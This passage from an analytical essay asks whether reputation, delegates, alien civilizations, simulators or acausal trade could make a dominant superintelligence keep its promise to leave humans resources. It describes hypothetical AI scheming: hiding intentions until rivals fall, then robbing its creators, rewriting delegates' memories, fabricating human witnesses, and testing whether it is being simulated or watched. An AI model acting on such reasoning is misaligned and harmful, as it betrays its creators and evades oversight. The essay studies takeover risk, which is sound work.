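Requiring a proof avoids this, but it also shuts out AIs that mean well and can't prove it. Critch and colleagues note that their program gives nothing to opponents whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if they would have cooperated. Protector is stricter, because it needs a proof about the treatment of humans as well as one about itself. Among AIs built from neural networks, a Protector might find few it could deal with. Its owner would then have a strong reason to drop the condition about humans and check only what affects the owner.

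## One dominant AI and the observers it might still have

Protector works only because other programs respond to what it does, and a superintelligence might have no equals to respond. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory. A dominant superintelligence would be a singleton, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own aims. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

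One agency might make a sudden breakthrough in AI and use its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. It could also win by force, though Bostrom warns that it could lose a great deal fighting strong opponents. Rivals might agree to form a singleton to end an arms race, and a catastrophe might lead them to agree sooner, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The successor that Yudkowsky and Soares expect rival AIs to build together would be a singleton by agreement. Bostrom also describes how a singleton could arise without anyone founding it. All advanced agents might come to share the same values, or a moral code might spread because its followers favour each other. The protective convention resembles such a code, but it covers only the treatment of the weak, so AIs that followed it could still pursue rival aims in everything else.

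How one AI comes to dominate matters to humans, because an AI that conquers the others pursues only its own aims, while a merger combines the aims of several. Suppose five equally strong AIs build a successor that weights their aims equally, and one of the five would spend 1% of its resources on humans. The successor would then spend 0.2% of all resources on humans, even with no peer watching it. The other four have little reason to object, since those resources come out of the fifth AI's share. But this spending depends on one of the AIs caring about humans, not on reputation.

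A singleton has no peers, however it forms, so V is zero in the inequality q × d × V > c and reputation can't constrain it. Fear of setting a precedent can't constrain it either, as Guive Assadi concedes, because nobody else is left to follow the precedent.

### The last round

Reputation starts to lose its value as soon as AIs expect a singleton. Suppose that a good name with its peers is worth 1 to a superintelligence in each period, and that its discount factor δ is 0.99. If the peers will always be there, the good name is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Now let π be the chance in each period that one AI wins outright. The winner no longer needs a reputation and the losers can't use theirs, so the value falls to

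V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − π)).

V is about 50 when π is 1% and about 17 when π is 5%. A selective keeper whose peers judge any breach harshly would give up as much as 90 to keep its promise when V is 100, but only 15 when π is 5%.

The decline is worse if everybody knows when the contest will end, because trust can then unravel backwards from the last round, as in Selten's chain store game. Kreps and Wilson's version of the game suggests that trust could last longer. If AIs think some of them may be universal keepers, they might go on behaving well until shortly before the end. The AIs also probably wouldn't know the end date.

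An AI that expects to defeat its rivals has a separate reason to wait before taking its humans' share. If it took the share while it still had rivals, they could infer that it no longer valued their trust, perhaps because it thought it had already won, and they might attack before it was too late. Once it has won, it can take the share without risk. If it waits, it loses only the use of the share in the meantime. The humans might therefore keep everything until the last rival falls, and the AI's record of treating them well would look best just before it robbed them.

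### How likely several comparable AIs are

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He expects better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder. He also thinks a singleton could last forever. But he gives no date, which matters to humans because if several comparable AIs shared the world for a thousand years first, reputation could protect humans for most of that time.

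Assadi addresses the narrower question of whether one AI will win suddenly. That could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. He relies on a model by researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

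Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that better software means proportionally more research. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the infinite series would take 24 months, though the real process would reach some limit before then. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows down. If r is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates much more gradually. At 1.2, a series also starting with a 12-month doubling takes nearly eight years, which gives rivals and governments time to respond.

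Assadi thinks it about 50% likely that r in AI has recently been above 1. The estimates are very noisy, and the one he considers most reliable, from the development of the chess engine Stockfish, is also the lowest. For things that are easy to measure, such as soybean yields, r is typically below 1, though estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He puts the chance of an explosion lower, at 5% to 10%, because more chips and data have contributed to AI's recent improvement. During an explosion the number of chips would be fixed, and AIs would have to produce their own data, which they could do for chess but not for geography. He last edited the essay in January 2026, and the estimate could change quickly if AIs learn to do most AI research without help.

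The leading developers are currently close together. In 2025 Stanford University's *AI Index* reported that the gap between the best and the tenth-best model on a public leaderboard had fallen from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. The lead has changed hands several times since. But a small gap now could become a very large one later. If r is 2 again, and a follower stays three months behind a leader whose series of doublings would finish in 24 months, the leader's software is 1.27 times as efficient as the follower's at the start, 4 times as efficient after 21 months and 16 times after 23. If r is below 1, the same three-month lag matters less and less over time.

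Public leaderboards also leave out the models that companies use only internally, where a lead would appear first. Even AIs that remain exactly equal could merge by agreement. So the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests there would be several comparable AIs at the start, but it doesn't show how long they would stay comparable or separate.

### Copies and delegates

A singleton might still care what somebody thinks of it. Let o be the chance that a particular audience exists and can affect the superintelligence. It keeps its promise to the humans if

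o × q × d × V > c,

where the other letters now refer to that audience. A rival that survived in hiding would be one example. If there is a 1% chance of such a rival, and a breach would lose the superintelligence 90 in dealings with it, the average loss is 0.9. That would save a share worth 0.5 and not one worth 10.

The most obvious audience is the superintelligence's own subordinates. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so an AI that controlled it would need delegates that could act without waiting for instructions. Bostrom notes that a singleton might use evolutionary methods to make the agents inside it more diverse, if that served its goals. Delegates with aims of their own would want something in return for their work and would have to trust the singleton to provide it.

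These delegates would learn more than a peer would from seeing the ruler rob the humans, because they, like the humans, can't retaliate. A delegate does its part first and depends on a much stronger party to keep its side of the deal later, as the humans did when they gave up their off switch. Suppose a million delegates each manage resources worth 1, and each would demand 1% of this in advance from a ruler known to cheat. The ruler would have to hand over 10,000 early, which could easily be a bigger loss than leaving the humans a planet worth 1.

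The singleton would prefer delegates to which it didn't have to promise anything. If it can build AIs that want exactly what it wants, it doesn't have to reward them, and they will approve of robbing its creators as much as it does. Copying itself may not produce such AIs. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, points out that if existing superintelligences each want high reward for themselves, a new one that wants high reward for itself may do them little good. A copy of such an AI would be a competitor with the same skills. An AI that wants paperclips, whoever makes them, doesn't have this problem.

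The outcome then depends on whether a superintelligence can control the aims of the minds it builds. Humans currently can't do this reliably, but a superintelligence would be better at it and could test each design for centuries. If it couldn't trust its designs, it might keep its delegates weak and closely watched. It could also write their memories so that they never hear of humans, which would make q zero. Delegates clever enough to realise that it controls their memories would have no reason to believe their memories of its honesty, so keeping a promise to humans would do little to win their trust.

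A singleton with nothing but subjects might also prefer them afraid, as the Athenian envoys at Melos did.

### Civilizations it might meet

An expanding singleton might eventually meet another one. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) estimates when that could happen. It models "grabby" civilizations, which all expand at the same speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them.

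Hanson and colleagues base their estimate on the observation that humans seem to have appeared far too early. If life has to get through n very improbable steps to produce something like humans, the chance of finishing within a time T grows as T to the power n. With n = 6, the middle value they use, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars will last a thousand times longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should appear long after today. Their explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline because a species like ours can appear only in a region they haven't reached.

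To estimate how common these civilizations are, Hanson and his coauthors treat humanity's date as typical of when grabby civilizations begin. They infer that the civilizations expand very fast, since slower ones would probably be visible in our sky. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. A summary on the project's website, *Grabby Aliens*, puts the meeting roughly a billion years away, and Hanson's median in the blog post *How Far To Grabby Aliens?* is about half a billion. These estimates rest on a single example, our own civilization, and assume that nothing is unusual about when and where it appeared.

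An audience that far away matters only to a very patient superintelligence. If it discounts the future by one part in a million each year, a meeting in 200 million years is worth practically nothing to it now. If it discounts by one part in a billion, the same meeting keeps 82% of its value, and a meeting in 2 billion years keeps 14%.

A patient superintelligence might think it would lose very little by leaving the humans a share. If it expects to hold 100,000 galaxies with 100 billion stars each, a single star system is one part in 10^16 of its resources. If good relations with its neighbours are worth 1% of everything to it, a one-in-a-billion chance that robbing the humans would ruin those relations is enough to make it leave them a star system. That chance isn't nearly enough to protect the significant fraction of the universe that the laboratory bargained for. Sparing the humans may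 also take more resources than the star system itself, since the superintelligence would have to make sure that they never built a rival.

The aliens would struggle to find out what happened. A singleton travelling at half the speed of light takes 200 million years to reach a point 100 million light years away. Light from the robbery gets there 100 million years before it. Aliens living there might have been watching, but they would need an optical telescope about 45 million kilometres wide, nearly a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, to see Earth as more than a dot. Even with that telescope, they could see what became of the planet but couldn't find out what anyone had promised.

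Aliens who met the singleton would have good reason to doubt its archives. Living humans would be better evidence, but a superintelligence that had exterminated humanity could create new humans shortly before the meeting and teach them a history in which it kept its word. If the aliens could detect this by inspecting the humans' minds, they could probably inspect the singleton itself and would hardly need the humans' testimony.

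It is also unclear whether alien observers would object to the dominant AI robbing humans. Aliens who still controlled their own machines might identify with the humans and refuse to trust an AI that had robbed its makers. Aliens that were themselves AIs and had robbed their own makers would learn only that the dominant AI was like them.

### Simulators and rivals it can only imagine

Some observers might affect a superintelligence without meeting it. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host," his term for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be superintelligences in distant galaxies or other universes, a god, or the operators of a computer simulation we live in. In the earlier *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), he notes that civilizations can disapprove of a type of act without knowing of every instance. Members of the host could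 therefore object to AIs that rob their creators even if they had never heard of this one.

Disapproval from an AI in an unreachable galaxy can't harm a superintelligence, but it could still matter if each can predict the other well. The distant AI could decide that, if it predicts the superintelligence treats humans well, it will use some of its own resources for things the superintelligence values. If the superintelligence expects this, it has a reason to treat humans well, even though the two never communicate. This is called acausal trade.

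Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* shows how the reasoning might go. An AI called 9-tsiak wakes up more than two billion years ago and realises within milliseconds that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence, and that any older one could destroy it. It plans to build terrible weapons and then negotiate its surrender. To save time, it simulates the older superintelligence and negotiates with the simulation. The simulated Older Brother answers that it too once woke up thinking it was probably not the first. It argues that, since neither knows whether it will turn out to be the stronger or the weaker, both are better off following a rule that the stronger spares the weaker and protects some of its values.

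The rule works as insurance, which not every AI would want. If two AIs are equally likely to be the stronger, each can expect half of the universe on average, whether the stronger takes everything or they agree to share equally. An AI that values each additional galaxy as much as the last one is indifferent between the two. A reader of the story, commenting as aphyer, points out that such an AI would prefer a 50.001% chance of everything to a certain half. If an AI's satisfaction grows only as the square root of its resources, and owning everything gives it a satisfaction of 1, then sharing gives it 0.71 on average and fighting gives it 0.50. Bostrom thinks human values also have diminishing returns, because people would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. He worries that AIs whose training has gone wrong would more often want as much as they can get. Those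 are also the AIs most likely to rob humans.

The pledge in the story has a gap that matters even more here. The Older Brother demands that 9-tsiak spare biological civilizations that might one day produce a superintelligence, because one of them could have produced the Older Brother. 9-tsiak agrees to spare "the planets and biological precursors of any potential superintelligences". Its own creators have already produced their superintelligence, so the reason for the rule no longer covers them. The same would be true of the humans in the bargain with the young AI. The AI that rules Earth at the end of the story looks after people, in a simulated Pacific Northwest under a fake sky, but the pledge doesn't require it to.

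Another reader, Loquat, doubts the rule even for other civilizations. An AI that is deciding what to do already exists, so its creators survived long enough to build it, and nothing it does now can change that. It might do better to make peace with existing superintelligences and conquer every species that hasn't built one yet. Alexander's characters reject this reasoning. They treat their choice as the output of an algorithm that other minds have already predicted, and they want to be the sort of algorithm that others let live. Decision theorists disagree about which view is right, and humans can't be sure which one a superintelligence would take.

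Humans could try to become such observers themselves. In 2024 David Matolcsi proposed on an online forum that humans promise to run simulations of AIs that have just taken over the world, if humans ever control a superintelligence. They would reward the simulated AIs that spared their creators by giving them resources in the real universe. An AI that had really taken over couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it thinks humans had a 1% chance of staying in control, and would then have set aside a millionth of all resources for the reward. Its expected reward for sparing humans is 10^−8 of all resources, while leaving them a star system would use 10^−16.

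This scheme has the same flaw as the original bargain, with the roles reversed. Humans who controlled the universe would gain nothing further by keeping their side of the deal, and the simulated AIs couldn't punish them. A superintelligence that didn't trust victorious humans to keep their word would ignore the offer. It might also reason that humans who can't understand how it works couldn't simulate it accurately, although humans with their own superintelligence probably could.

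### What such observers would want

An observer protects humans only if it wants superintelligences to treat their creators well, and nobody knows what the cosmic host wants. Bostrom's paper is mostly about how humans should behave, and he doesn't claim that the host wants this. He argues that humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, and that insisting that human norms prevail no matter what may be objectionable and unwise. His extreme case is a superintelligence that would shut itself down if it estimated that the host preferred it not to exist. An AI that obedient would presumably also abandon its creators if the host preferred that.

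In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom guesses at what the norms might contain. He suggests we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, cooperate when everyone can gain, be modest, and secure resources that can later come under the control of cosmic norms. The first suggestion would protect humans if the host cares about them. The last might work against them, since a host that wanted more resources might object to leaving a star system to people who do nothing useful with it.

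Bostrom asks whether giving powerful agents the most influence over norms comes too close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must, the best-known line from the Melian talks. He answers that norms protecting the weak can still arise. Some powerful agents care about the weak and use their influence to help them, and a faction of the elite may offer the wider population protection in return for help against another faction. Both happen in human history, but neither has an obvious parallel for a species that can't help anybody. He adds, without presenting it as a cosmic norm, that we may want our AI to cherish its parents and look after them in their old age, and that "a little might go a long way".

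Some observers might not want a superintelligence to treat its creators well. Bostrom considers a host that consists mostly of AIs whose training went wrong. If such failures usually produce the same goal, these AIs may prefer that ours goes wrong too, because it would then share their goal. They would have no obvious reason to object if it robbed its creators in the process. A commenter on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, suntzuanime, recommends murdering every younger superintelligence and every civilization that might build one. An AI that followed this rule would not expect anyone to spare it.

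These possibilities weaken the case for leaving humans a tiny share, and by more than it first appears. When that share is one part in 10^16, a one-in-a-billion chance of a friendly observer seems enough to justify leaving it to them, but an equal chance of a hostile observer cancels this reason, so only the difference between the two chances matters. Friendly observers may be somewhat more likely, since weaker agents everywhere would benefit from a norm against robbing the weak, and every civilization began weak. But a superintelligence might weigh such tiny differences in ways that nobody can predict, or refuse to act on them.

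Possible observers can also lose their influence if the superintelligence works out that they don't exist. Bostrom concedes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed civilization might no longer have. He is writing about a later stage of humanity, but the point applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. For example, he mentions that simulators might run a world only until somebody builds a superintelligence. An AI that was still running a year later could rule out simulators of that kind. An AI that feared a thousand-year test could wait a thousand years and then take the humans' planet.

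A superintelligence might be able to find out sooner whether it is in a simulation if it made itself harder to simulate. If it turned a galaxy into computers, any simulators would have to do the same computations, fake the results or stop. It could choose problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, so that faking would fail. If the computers kept producing correct answers, the superintelligence would have evidence that either nobody was simulating it or the simulators had far more computing power than a galaxy can supply. In the second case, it might still leave the humans alone. If it concluded that nobody was simulating it, it would have to decide whether observers it couldn't test for, such as a superintelligence in another universe, were reason enough to leave humans a planet.
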